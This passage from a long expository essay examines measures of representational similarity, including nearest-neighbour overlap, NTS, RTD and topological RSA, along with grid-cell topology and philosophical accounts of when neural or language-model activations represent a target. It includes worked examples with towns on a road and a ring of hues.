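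Both measures depend only on the order of distances, although researchers often call them topological. Neighbour lists use the order of each item's distances to the others, and Kruskal's algorithm uses the order of all the distances. Any two networks with the same order of distances get a perfect score on both, so these measures are partial tests of the ordinal grade.

These measures can also fail to match topology in either direction. Suppose a straight road has 100 towns, with gaps that grow steadily from one end to the other. Every town's nearest neighbour is the one before it, except for the first town. If a network keeps the towns in order but makes the gaps shrink instead, every town's nearest neighbour is the one after it, except for the last town. The topology is unchanged, but only the two end towns keep their nearest neighbours, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 0.02.

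Now suppose the 100 towns are evenly spaced on a ring road, and a network opens the ring into a horseshoe by widening the gap between two neighbouring towns and leaving the other gaps unchanged. The loop is gone, but with *k* = 2 the overlap is still 0.99, because only the two towns at the break have each lost one neighbour. Spanning trees don't detect the difference any better, because a tree never contains a loop.

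### Merge order and divergence

Wang and Hu use spanning trees to define a score, normalised topological similarity (NTS). NTS is the Spearman correlation between the two networks' link lengths, calculated over every link that appears in either network's tree. A second version replaces each link's length with the threshold at which its two items first become connected, directly or through other items.

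NTS ignores some differences that affect CKA. In an illustration from the NTS paper, two arrangements have a CKA of about 0.68, but their points merge in the same order, so their NTS is 1. But Network 3 scores −0.5 on both versions of NTS, although it has the same spanning tree and topology as the road. NTS tests the order in which items connect, so it belongs to the ordinal grade.

Wang and Hu applied NTS to 17 language models, using their activations for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, while NTS varied more. DeepSeek made one of the 17 by distillation, training a Qwen2.5 model further on the outputs of its own model R1. The distilled model's similarity to the Qwen2.5 family was low under CKA but high under NTS. Wang and Hu conclude that NTS can reveal a model's ancestry after distillation has changed its geometry. This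 seems plausible, though they chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best, so the difference might be smaller at other layers. They also compared models only with each other, so their results are not evidence that any of these activations represent a particular target.

Representation topology divergence (RTD), proposed by Serguei Barannikov and colleagues, uses the sizes of distances as well as their order. It builds a combined space in which the distance between two items is the smaller of their distances in the two networks, so items link up as soon as they are close in either. It then adds up how much longer one network's pieces and holes last than they do in the combined space. A faster version, RTD-lite, considers only pieces. It subtracts the total length of the combined space's spanning tree from that of each network's own tree and averages the two results.

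The road's tree has length 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and so does Network 3's. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each pair gives 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 2 for C–D, so the combined tree has length 4. RTD-lite is therefore 7 − 4 = 3 in both directions. Network 1 is the road at double size, so the combined space is the road. RTD-lite is 0 in one direction and 7 in the other, and the average of 3.5 makes a perfect metric match look worse than Network 3.

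Researchers reduce this problem by first dividing each network's distances by one of its larger distances, such as the 0.9 quantile. The table uses the longest distance instead, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Measure | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Share of spanning tree kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NTS | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| RTD-lite (0 means no difference) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

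All three networks match the road at the topological grade, but only the spanning-tree comparison counts them all as perfect matches. RTD-lite penalises even Network 2, which has the distances in the right order but in the wrong proportions.

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes experiments that used RTD to track image classifiers during training. RTD between a network's activations and those of the final trained network decreased as training went on. RTD between trained models also correlated with how often their predictions disagreed, though the survey notes that this relationship needs more experiments.

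RTD seems less suitable for comparing different layers. Wang and Hu point out that it has no upper limit, that it tends to grow with the number of items, and that a few pairs of items can account for much of the total. When they compared the layers of ten small image classifiers, a symmetric variant of RTD-lite sometimes placed the last layer closer to an early layer than to a middle one. NTS and CKA gave the expected pattern, with similarity falling as layers got further apart. The topological measures did detect a sharp change that CKA missed at the final pooling layer, where the network stops extracting local features and averages over the whole image.

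### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose a version of RSA that can be adjusted to emphasise topology or geometry. It applies two thresholds, a lower one *l* and an upper one *u*, to every entry *d* of the dissimilarity matrix:

- if *d* ≤ *l*, the new entry is 0
- if *l* < *d* < *u*, the new entry is (*d* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)
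- if *d* ≥ *u*, the new entry is 1

If *l* is 0 and *u* is the largest distance, this only rescales the original matrix. As *l* and *u* get closer together, the result approaches a matrix that records only which items are neighbours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte compress differences among very small distances and among very large ones for two reasons. Noise can easily distort small distances, so differences among them may mean little. Differences among large distances may also mean little, because once a brain region can perfectly distinguish two stimuli, moving their representations further apart does not help it. They compare a representation to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things can be far apart in any direction. They therefore suspect that large distances vary between individuals for no functional reason.

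In their tests, they replaced the distances with ranks before applying the thresholds. For the four towns, with *l* = 2 and *u* = 5, the ranks 1 to 6 become 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Network 2 gives the same matrix as the road because it has the same ranks. Network 3 differs from the road in four of the six entries. In this form, topological RSA is another ordinal measure, but it ignores the order among the smallest distances and among the largest.

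Lin and Kriegeskorte also define a matrix of geodesic distances, which are distances along paths through the data. They link all pairs of items whose distance is below *u*, set the length of each link to the pair's new entry, and find the shortest path between every two items. If no path exists, the distance is infinite. With enough towns on the hairpin, and with distances instead of ranks, this method would approximately recover distances along the road, up to a common scale.

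Unlike the ordinary distance between two items, the result depends on which other items are in the sample, because the path between the two passes through them.

To demonstrate the difference from ordinary RSA, Lin and Kriegeskorte constructed four hypothetical representations of 40 stimuli, all based on a figure eight. In two of them, one flat and one bent, the curve crosses itself and so has two holes. In the other two, one flat and one bent, the curve narrowly misses itself and has only one hole. The crossing moves only a few points by a small amount, so it barely changed the ordinary dissimilarity matrices. Comparing these matrices grouped the representations by whether they were flat or bent.

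With *l* = 0 and *u* = 0.075, the thresholded matrices showed the crossing as a prominent patch of small distances between stimuli that are far apart along the curve. The geodesic matrices showed it even more clearly, because a crossing creates shortcuts between many pairs of stimuli. Given noiseless data and a suitable threshold, the method can therefore detect a difference that ordinary RSA barely detects. If *u* were larger than the gap in the near miss, the near miss would also look like a crossing.

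### Tests on brain regions and network layers

The first test used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 images of faces, objects and places. Lin and Kriegeskorte took one person's thresholded matrix for one of eight visual brain regions, and guessed the region by finding which region's average matrix in the other 23 people was closest. They repeated this for every person and region, with many choices of *l* and *u*.

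The most accurate setting was *l* = 0.40 and *u* = 0.65, which ignores the order of the smallest 40% of distances and the largest 35%. But many other settings did about as well, and those that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from those that emphasised geometry (*p* = 0.434). Settings with both thresholds low, which detect only whether items are very close neighbours, did significantly worse than either.

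This suggests that the middle of the distance range holds most of the information that distinguishes these regions. It gives little support to the idea that local neighbourhoods are what regions in different people have in common. A non-significant difference among 24 people also doesn't show that the two kinds of setting are equally good.

The second test used ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, and the same 62 images. The task was to use the other nine copies to identify which layer a matrix came from. Lin and Kriegeskorte added increasing amounts of random noise to the distances. The topological and geometric settings did not differ significantly when the noise was low, but the geometric settings did better when its standard deviation was 0.2 or more. Purely local settings were again sometimes significantly worse.

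One motivation for topological RSA was robustness to noise, so it is surprising that topology matched geometry at first but did worse as noise increased. This may be because the full matrix has more entries that carry some independent information, and averaging over them reduces the noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that their results don't support replacing geometry with topology in general.

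Their better reason for using topological RSA is that some theories predict only a topology. A theory might predict that the orientations of a striped pattern form a loop, because a half turn brings the stripes back to where they started. Many dissimilarity matrices are compatible with a loop, so ordinary RSA has no single matrix to test. But the visual system may represent horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than diagonal ones, and a loop leaves this out because it affects the distances and not the connections.

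Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend comparing the graph such a theory predicts directly with the dissimilarity matrix from the brain, which avoids choosing *l* and *u* for the data. Researchers who try several thresholds should correct for the number tried and report all of them.

### The torus in grid cells

Each grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a repeating hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing belong to the same module. Because the pattern repeats, the floor divides into identical tiles, and a module should have the same activity at corresponding points in every tile. Leaving a tile on one side is therefore equivalent to re-entering it on the other. Gluing opposite sides of a tile together makes a torus, so a module's activity patterns should form a torus too.

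Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, using recordings of 7,671 cells in three rats. They identified six modules of grid cells in these recordings, reduced each module's activity to six dimensions and applied persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology. A torus should have four long bars, one for its single piece, two for its loops and one for its cavity. All six modules had these four bars while the rats foraged in an open box, and each bar was longer than any from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

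Four long bars do not prove that a shape is a torus, because a hollow ball with two loops of wire attached also has one piece, two loops and one cavity. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, counting holes determines a shape's topology only if the shape is two-dimensional around every point, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable (unlike a Möbius strip, it has no path that turns a traveller into a mirror image). Gardner and colleagues found further evidence for a torus by using the two loops to give every activity pattern a position on it. The vast majority of grid cells fired around a single position on the torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus also predicted the cells' activity in the box better than the rat's physical position did.

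The torus cannot be a trivial match of the kind described earlier. The floor of the box has no loops or cavities, so a continuous one-to-one code for the rat's position would form a flat sheet. A torus means that each module has the same activity at many different places. The torus matches the rat's position *within a tile*, and the activity of one module isn't enough to determine which tile the rat is in.

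Lin and Kriegeskorte mention a similar finding in V1, where activity patterns appear to form a sphere whose two dimensions may be the orientation and spacing of stripes. All combinations of orientation and spacing would form a tube, because orientation is a loop and spacing is a line. A sphere is a tube with each end closed to a point, so V1 would respond the same way to every orientation at the finest spacing and at the coarsest.

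The grid-cell torus also persisted when distances were distorted. When the rats ran on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagonal pattern on the floor became irregular, but the four long bars remained and the cells kept similar positions on the torus. A metric comparison with the floor would have given different results in the two environments.

What produces the torus is less clear. Because the firing maps repeat, a module's activity, averaged at each place, should form some kind of torus. But di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found in real recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus.

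Gardner and colleagues also found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. They take this as evidence that connections within the network generate the torus, since the sleeping rats were not receiving the usual information about their location. If so, the torus is present whether or not the activity is tracking where the rat is. The evidence that the activity represents location comes from the waking rats. As they moved across the floor, the activity moved correspondingly across the torus.

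## Which transformations should leave content unchanged

Anyone who claims that a layer represents a road, and not merely that two tables of numbers are alike, needs a reason to ignore some transformations and not others. Klein could call the choice of transformations arbitrary because he was classifying geometries.

At least four considerations can give a reason to treat a transformation as leaving content unchanged: the processing that follows the layer, the structure of the target, the differences between systems that do the same job, and what the task and training method leave undetermined. These don't always support the same transformations.

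### What later processing uses

Place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire mostly when the rat is in one place. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate each other. Later, while the rat is still, its place cells can fire in sequences that run from its current location towards a goal. According to several models of route-finding, the rat takes the route whose sequence reaches the goal soonest. If so, the relation "cell *a* activates cell *b*" corresponds to "place *a* is near place *b*", and the rat finds its way because of this correspondence.

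The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses this case to explain when a correspondence contributes to content. The system has to exploit the correspondence, which requires that later processing be sensitive to the relation among the inner states and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's success at its tasks. Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends this account against three reviewers of his 2018 book of the same name.

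On this account, a change leaves content the same if it doesn't affect later processing. For example, moving a place cell to another spot in the tissue doesn't change the content if the cell's connections stay the same.

Which other changes matter depends on how the rat finds routes. Suppose one route has a single 50-millisecond transition between place cells, and another has two 20-millisecond transitions. A rat that minimises total time chooses the second route, because 40 is less than 50. Doubling all the times would not alter its choice. But adding 20 milliseconds to every transition would make the totals 70 and 80, so the rat would choose the first route, even though the order of the three transition times would not change. This procedure therefore requires the times to match real distances at the metric grade. A rat that minimised the number of transitions would need only the connections,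 which belong to the topological grade.

Neither procedure uses distances between activation patterns. A dissimilarity matrix for the place cells could therefore match the floor closely without capturing the relation the rat uses.

It is also uncertain which relation the rat exploits. In *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), Elisabeth Camp asks when exploiting a spatial or topological correspondence amounts to having a map. She describes three ways rats might use place cells. A rat might keep a list of the pairs of places it has travelled between. It might run through chains of cells one at a time and compare how long they take. Or activity might spread across the whole network of cells at once, which comes closest to an ordinary map.

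Shea accepts that the list would not exploit the relation between the cells, because that relation would have no further role once the list existed. He also accepts that much of his evidence is compatible with a list, and he agrees with another reviewer, John Krakauer, that the evidence that these sequences guide navigation is not yet conclusive.

One can test whether a system exploits a correspondence by changing it. If strengthening the correspondence makes the system more likely to succeed, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is evidence of exploitation. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, applies this test to simple detectors. A photoreceptor fires at a different rate for each intensity of light, so the order of its firing rates can match the order of the intensities perfectly. But the mechanism would work just as well if we replaced these rates with others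 in any order, as long as each intensity still had its own rate and each rate had the appropriate effect further on. The system therefore does not use the relations among the rates, even though they match the relations among the intensities.

### Exploited relations in language models

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account to models that only receive and produce text. Williams distinguishes whether later processing is causally sensitive to a relation among activations from whether the model succeeds because that relation corresponds to a particular target.

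In a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, certain layers of a language model added a particular vector to the activations when the model named Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Without this vector, the model would have answered "Poland". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" changed the answer to "Beijing", and it changed "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

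Williams extends this result by speculating that some layers might compute the displacement from France to Paris in activation space and then apply it to Poland. Later processing would then be sensitive to a relation between patterns. He leaves open whether language models are also sensitive to distances.

If Williams is right, the relation that these models use does not fit neatly into any of the three grades. An invertible linear map can change all the distances between the patterns for France, Paris, Poland and Warsaw, and even the order of those distances. But if the step from France to Paris equals the step from Poland to Warsaw, the two steps remain equal after the map. A metric match also preserves equal steps, but an ordinal match need not.

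The second question is difficult because several targets can correspond to the same activations. For example, a language model's activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. But they may also mirror the statistics of how people use colour words, and the model might be using only those statistics. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit each structure more closely in turn, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

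A model's training determines what counts as good performance. A model trained only to predict the next piece of text succeeds by giving probable continuations. If developers also train a model on human ratings of its answers, its tasks can include answering correctly. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. Naming Warsaw as the capital would still be a success for the first model but a failure for the second. So even if two models had identical activations and later layers, their activations might have different targets.

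Williams considers a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues a step towards such a test. Chen's team found directions in two older models' activations that seemed to encode latitude and longitude, and pushed the activations for city names along them. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them closer helped a little. But the team did not test any rival target, and they counted true answers as successes although the models' training had rewarded only probable text.

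### Whether the next layer can absorb the distances

The argument for similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear map *A* of the activations was that the next layer's weights can cancel *A*. If content depends only on what affects later processing, this argument seems to show that neither the distances between activations nor the order of those distances carries content, since *A* can change both. Kornblith and colleagues replied that stretching the activations affects training, but this doesn't show that a trained network uses its distances.

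However, the argument depends on changing the activations and the weights that follow them together. Suppose a printer stretches a street plan to twice its width and adds separate scales for east–west and north–south distances. Readers can still work out how far apart two streets are by measuring distances on the paper. If the printer stretches the plan but keeps the old scale, readers get the wrong answer. Similarly, stretching a layer's activations without adjusting the weights will usually change what the network does. The argument therefore shows that distances have no content independently of the weights that follow them, but not that distances are irrelevant to a particular network with the weights it has.

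Dot-product attention, which transformers use to move information between words, is an example of processing that depends on relations between patterns. The network multiplies each word's pattern by a matrix *W*<sub>Q</sub> to get a query and by a matrix *W*<sub>K</sub> to get a key. The dot product of one word's query and another's key helps determine how much information passes between them. If the first word has pattern *x* and the second has pattern *x′*, this dot product equals *x*ᵀ*Mx′*, where *M* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>.

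New values of *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> could compensate for any invertible linear map of the patterns. But in a finished network, *M* is a fixed object in Klein's sense, like the arrow on the sheet of paper. A linear map *A* then leaves all the dot products unchanged exactly when *A*ᵀ*MA* = *M*. If *M* were the identity matrix, these maps would be the rotations and reflections, so lengths and angles would matter. With a different *M*, the network would be sensitive to a different geometry, which might differ greatly from the Euclidean geometry used in a dissimilarity matrix.

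Even new weights cannot always compensate for stretching an axis. Transformers usually rescale each pattern to a standard length before the attention step. The patterns (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns them into (9, 4) and (12, 3), with lengths of about 9.8 and 12.4. If the network then rescales them to length 1 and the next weights undo the stretch, the patterns end up with lengths of 0.51 and 0.40 instead of 1. No single matrix can correct this for every pattern, because the error depends on the pattern. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths.

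Noise and limited precision also restrict which transformations the next layer can undo. Suppose two patterns differ by 1 along some axis, and *A* shrinks that axis by a factor of a thousand, so they now differ by 0.001. If the computer rounds activations to the nearest 0.01, the patterns may become identical, and multiplying by a thousand cannot restore the difference. If the layer instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, multiplying by a thousand raises that standard deviation to 10, ten times the original difference.

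Because of noise, two activation patterns must be some minimum distance apart for later layers to distinguish them reliably. Once they are easy to tell apart, noise does not make it matter whether they are twice or three times as far apart as another pair.

### What the target's structure ignores

Even if a network is sensitive to distances between its activations, what it represents may have no distances to match. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and there is no fact about how much. A network that places the three drinks at 0, 1 and 2 along an axis can represent this preference as well as one that places them at 0, 1 and 9.

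Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, proposes a standard that suits this case. He argues that structural representation is analog representation, as in a thermometer. The height of the liquid represents temperature because the two rise and fall together, and equal rises in temperature don't have to produce equal rises in height. The liquid can also stay still while the temperature changes slightly, which only means the thermometer has limited resolution.

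Distances contain more information than a preference requires, but they leave out its direction. Reflecting the axis preserves every distance while swapping the favourite drink with the least favourite. A dissimilarity matrix therefore cannot distinguish a preference for tea over water from the reverse, whichever comparator is used. Klein's method allows us to fix the direction as an extra object.

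A street plan has more structure, because walkers care how long the streets are. Resizing the whole plan does no harm if they know the scale, but stretching it along one axis misrepresents some of the streets. Distances again leave something out, because a mirror image preserves them all but turns every left turn into a right turn.

The hue circle is harder to classify. Hues form a loop from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, but it isn't obvious whether to measure the distance between two of them along the arc or straight across the circle. Opposite hues are twice as far apart as hues a quarter of the way round from each other if measured along the arc, but only about 1.41 times as far apart if measured straight across. Both methods put all the pairs in the same order, so people's rankings of the differences between hues cannot show which is right. Euclidean distance in activation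 space is measured straight across, so a layer that arranged hues in a circle would be a perfect metric match only for the straight-across distances.

Ben Blumson asks in *Distance and Dissimilarity* (2018) whether degrees of dissimilarity are like distances. He starts from comparisons such as "beef is more like venison than turkey is like duck". If the comparisons are consistent and meet some mild conditions, we can always find distances that agree with them. For example, we can assign every pair of different items a number between 1 and 2 in the right order. Any two of these numbers add up to more than 2, so the direct route between two items is never longer than a detour through a third. But only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so we can't conclude that a pair assigned 1.8 is one and a half times as different as a pair assigned 1.2.

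Ratios require something like laying measuring rods end to end. If venison is between beef and kangaroo, and equally different from both, then kangaroo is twice as different from beef as venison is. The theorem Blumson discusses guarantees a ratio scale under two main conditions. First, whenever one pair is at least as different as another, some item must lie between the members of the first pair and differ from one of them by exactly as much as the members of the second pair differ from each other. Second, for any given difference, it must be possible to get from any item to any other in a finite number of steps no bigger than that difference.

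Blumson argues that actual things fail the first condition. No actual meat lies between turkey and duck and differs from turkey exactly as much as venison differs from beef. If we include all *possible* things, the gaps are easier to fill, but the second condition fails. For example, there could be an infinite library containing every finite book, and nobody could ever turn a home library into it by adding one book at a time.

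These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Blumson acknowledges. For towns A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a road, the comparisons determine the ratios of the distances exactly, because A–B equals B–C and A–C equals C–D. They do not for towns at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Blumson considers cases like the first lucky accidents, and infers that dissimilarity in general is not like distance.

That seems a good reason to doubt a metric match with dissimilarity between arbitrary things. It is a much weaker objection to a metric match with hue or brightness, because there is a shade between any two noticeably different shades, and a finite number of small steps leads from any shade to any other. A metric claim about one layer's content needs a ratio scale only for its own target. Anyone who makes such a claim should therefore say why the target has one, which will be difficult for many sets of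 concepts or word meanings.

### What varies between systems that do the same job

Another approach is to look at how real systems differ. Two mice with good eyesight have different neurons and connections, and the differences in their activity probably do not matter much for seeing. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for testing models of the brain.

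The inter-animal transform class (IATC) is the strictest set of functions that maps neural responses between subjects in a natural population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, the reorderings of units are stricter than the linear maps, since every reordering is a linear map but not vice versa. A good model of a brain area should map onto each animal, and each animal onto the model, by functions in this class, just as the animals map onto one another.

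Nobody can search every possible set of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar candidates. The strictest, soft matching, pairs individual units but allows the two systems to have different numbers of them. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalizes large weights. The most flexible was a seven-layer neural network.

They judged each candidate by how well it predicted one subject's responses from another's in the same area, and by its specificity. Specificity is high when, under that candidate, responses from the same area are similar across subjects and responses from different areas are not. They measured it as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average dissimilarity between a set of responses and those from the same area in other subjects, and *b* is its average dissimilarity to those from other areas.

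Suppose a moderate method gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, so specificity is 0.75. A method that is too strict finds everything dissimilar, so it might give *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.9, for a specificity of 0.22. A method that is too flexible can map almost anything onto anything, so it might give *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, for a specificity of 0.5.

The first population was simulated and consisted of copies of an image-recognition network that models the mouse's visual cortex. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle-layer activations from another's only moderately well, as if the copies had learned quite different things.

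The main cause was the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. These networks used softplus, which turns an input *z* into ln(1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>). Suppose a unit in one copy receives the inputs −4, 0 and 4 for three images, and a unit in another copy has learned the opposite sign and receives 4, 0 and −4. A linear map relates the two sets of inputs perfectly. But after softplus, the first unit's activations are 0.02, 0.69 and 4.02, and the second's are 4.02, 0.69 and 0.02. The best straight-line prediction of one from the other explains only 55% of the variance.

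Throughout the network, the copies were close to linearly related before each activation function, diverged after it, and were close to linearly related again at the next layer's inputs. Thobani and colleagues call this "zippering". Their own candidate, the zippering transform, undoes the softplus, applies a linear map and reapplies the softplus.

The zippering transform predicted responses much better than ridge regression and about as well as the seven-layer network, and it had the highest specificity of any method. Soft matching did worst on prediction. The seven-layer network blurred the differences between layers, although its specificity was slightly higher than that of ridge regression.

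After the activation function, the copies differ by the zippering transform, which bends straight lines and so rules out a metric or even a linear match. The transform is still far more constrained than an arbitrary continuous deformation. The grade at which two layers match can therefore depend on whether a researcher records the units' activity before or after the activation function.

The mouse data were recordings from six brain areas across 31 mice viewing 118 visual stimuli. Soft matching again predicted worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and an approximate version of the zippering transform did best. In brain scans of seven visual areas in people viewing 1,000 natural images, soft matching also did worst, but zippering was no better than ridge regression. Thobani and colleagues suspect that the scans are too coarse to reveal the effect of the activation function.

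All three populations provide evidence that strict mappings lose specificity, but the evidence that very flexible mappings also lose it comes mainly from the simulated networks, because there were too few human data to fit the seven-layer network.

Thobani and colleagues also found that the direction of the mapping matters. Some networks that model the human visual cortex include a constraint that encourages nearby units to respond alike. Predicting brain responses from the models hardly separated these networks from others, but predicting the models' responses from the brain did, because that direction can reveal features in a model that the brain lacks. The functions in an IATC need not have inverses, so, unlike Klein's transformations, they don't always form a group.

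This method suits its purpose of finding models with the right mechanism, but it seems less suited to determining content. Its class of transformations depends on which variations occur in the population, and some harmless ones may never occur. If all the networks had the same starting weights and training data, the identity map would be enough to relate them, and the method would treat even a harmless rotation as a significant difference. Thobani and colleagues themselves question whether the variation produced by different random starting weights resembles the variation between real brains.

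Conversely, some of the variation between people may reflect differences in what they represent. In Victor and colleagues' experiment on perceived brightness, one dimension described some people's judgments much better than others'. If we used such differences to define which transformations leave content unchanged, we would be assuming that these people represent the same things, which is what a content claim is supposed to establish.

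### What task and training leave open

We can also ask what all networks that do the same task must have in common. The last layer of a typical classifier or language model is a good example. An input *x* produces a pattern *f*(*x*) in that layer, and each possible answer *y* has a list of weights *g*(*y*). The dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) is the answer's score, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

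Suppose two networks with *d* units in their last layers give the same probabilities for every input. Then they agree on the ratio of the probabilities of any two answers. The logarithm of this ratio for answers *y* and *y*₀ is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)), so this number is the same in both networks. Choose *d* answers for which the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) point in independent directions, and make them the rows of a matrix *L*. The same answers give a matrix *L′* for the second network. Then *Lf*(*x*) = *L′f′*(*x*), and because *L* is invertible,

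*f*(*x*) = *L*⁻¹*L′f′*(*x*).

The last layers are therefore related by a linear map, which has an inverse if the first network's patterns span all *d* dimensions. Researchers call this property linear identifiability. The task rules out bending and tearing in the last layer, but it does not determine distances. Earlier layers are even less constrained, because the layers that follow can also undo some kinds of bending.

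Training can narrow the choice. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *w*₁ to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by *w*₂, and the output must be six times the input. The weights could be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or any other pair whose product is 6. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second. The smallest possible sum is 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. Minimising this penalty fixes the scale of the hidden activation but not its sign.

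With more units and no activation functions, the same penalty is smallest when *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ = *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂, and the solutions that minimise it differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. These solutions all have the same distances between hidden-layer activations, although the task alone does not determine those distances. This mathematical result is about simple linear networks, and many other factors affect practical networks. But it shows that a training method can favour one set of distances even when the task allows many.

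Almudévar and Ortega treat this freedom more generally. They define "usable information" as how much having a representation reduces the smallest error achievable by predictors from a limited family, such as the linear maps. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same is true for reconstructing the input, which is the most detailed task possible.

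Enlarging the family of predictors never makes two layers less similar, so layers that differ when the predictor is limited to rotations may be equivalent when it can use any linear map. Similarity on a detailed task also implies similarity on any coarser task whose answers are determined by the detailed ones. In an experiment with images from 100 classes sorted into 20 broader groups, pairs of layers were nearly always at least as similar for the groups as for the classes. Whether a difference between layers matters therefore depends on whether it affects the task and whether the predictor can undo it.

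Almudévar and Ortega conclude that no similarity measure is right for every purpose and that researchers have to choose a family of predictors. For claims about content, however, the choice should not be entirely up to the researcher. If content depends on what the system exploits, the appropriate predictors are those the system contains, namely its later layers.

### A ring of hues

To see where the four approaches disagree, suppose a layer with two units places six hues evenly around a circle of radius 1, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, with red at (1, 0) and cyan at (−1, 0). Doubling the first unit's activations turns the circle into an oval. The table gives the distances for each kind of pair.

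| Pairs of hues | Steps apart on the hue circle | Circle | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow, green–cyan, cyan–blue, magenta–red | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Yellow–green, blue–magenta | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Green–blue, yellow–magenta | 2 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Red–green, red–blue, yellow–cyan, cyan–magenta | 2 | 1.73 | 3.12 |
| Yellow–blue, green–magenta | 3 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Red–cyan | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If hues have only a cyclic order, an oval arrangement of activations represents them as well as a circle does, because both keep the hues in the same order around the loop. If some hues are also more alike than others, the oval gets some of these similarities wrong, because it puts green closer to blue than to yellow. The circle gets the order of similarities right, but it is a metric match only if we measure hue differences in straight lines across the hue circle rather than around it.

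If the next layers only have to name each hue, they can learn a separate response to each pattern, and the relations among the patterns matter no more than those among a photoreceptor's firing rates. The layer then does not represent similarities between hues, so the oval cannot misrepresent them.

Suppose the network answers questions like "Is green more like yellow or blue?" by picking the larger dot product. In the circle, green's dot product with yellow is 0.5 and its dot product with blue is −0.5, so the network answers "yellow". In the oval, the dot products are −0.25 and 0.25, so it answers "blue". If the weights that produce the queries and keys halve the first coordinate, the network answers "yellow" again. Whether doubling the first unit's activations changes the content therefore depends on whether the weights change with them.

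If comparing a population of real networks requires linear maps, a circle and an oval of hue activations count as the same, because a linear map takes one exactly onto the other, but if rotations are enough, they count as different. This doesn't depend on whether any network uses its ring to compare hues.

**Task and training.** Training a network to name the hues from this layer does not determine whether the layer arranges them in a circle or an oval, as linear identifiability implies. A penalty on the weights can determine this, but it does not necessarily favour the circle. Suppose a linear network receives each hue's coordinates on the circle and has to reproduce them. The sum of the squared weights is 4 with a circular hidden layer and 6.25 with an oval one. If the network instead has to output the first coordinate at four times its size, the sum is 19 with the circle and 10 with the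 oval. The penalty then favours the oval, in which distances reflect how much the output depends on each coordinate, not how similar the hues are.

We can use the population and the training to predict which shapes will occur, and the target to determine which shapes would be accurate. But two networks whose activations form the same oval can differ in content if one only names hues and the other compares them. A researcher could find out which kind of network she has by doubling the first unit's activations, keeping the weights fixed, and checking whether the network's answers about green change.

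## Whether a degree of resemblance can support a claim of content

Even when a researcher knows which transformations to ignore, she usually has to infer content from a partial match. The simplest approach is to let content come in degrees too, so that a network whose activations for colours nearly match ours would have nearly our concepts of colours. Philosophers were arguing about this idea in the early 1990s, before RSA existed.

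### Fodor and Lepore against Churchland

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a many-dimensional space, and that two concepts have similar content if they are close together. In a simplified example, the dimensions are properties of faces, such as nose width, and two faces look alike if their points are close. One attraction of this view, known as state-space semantics, is that it doesn't require a criterion for when two people's concepts are exactly the same. Such a criterion would be hard to give, because people differ in their beliefs about almost everything.

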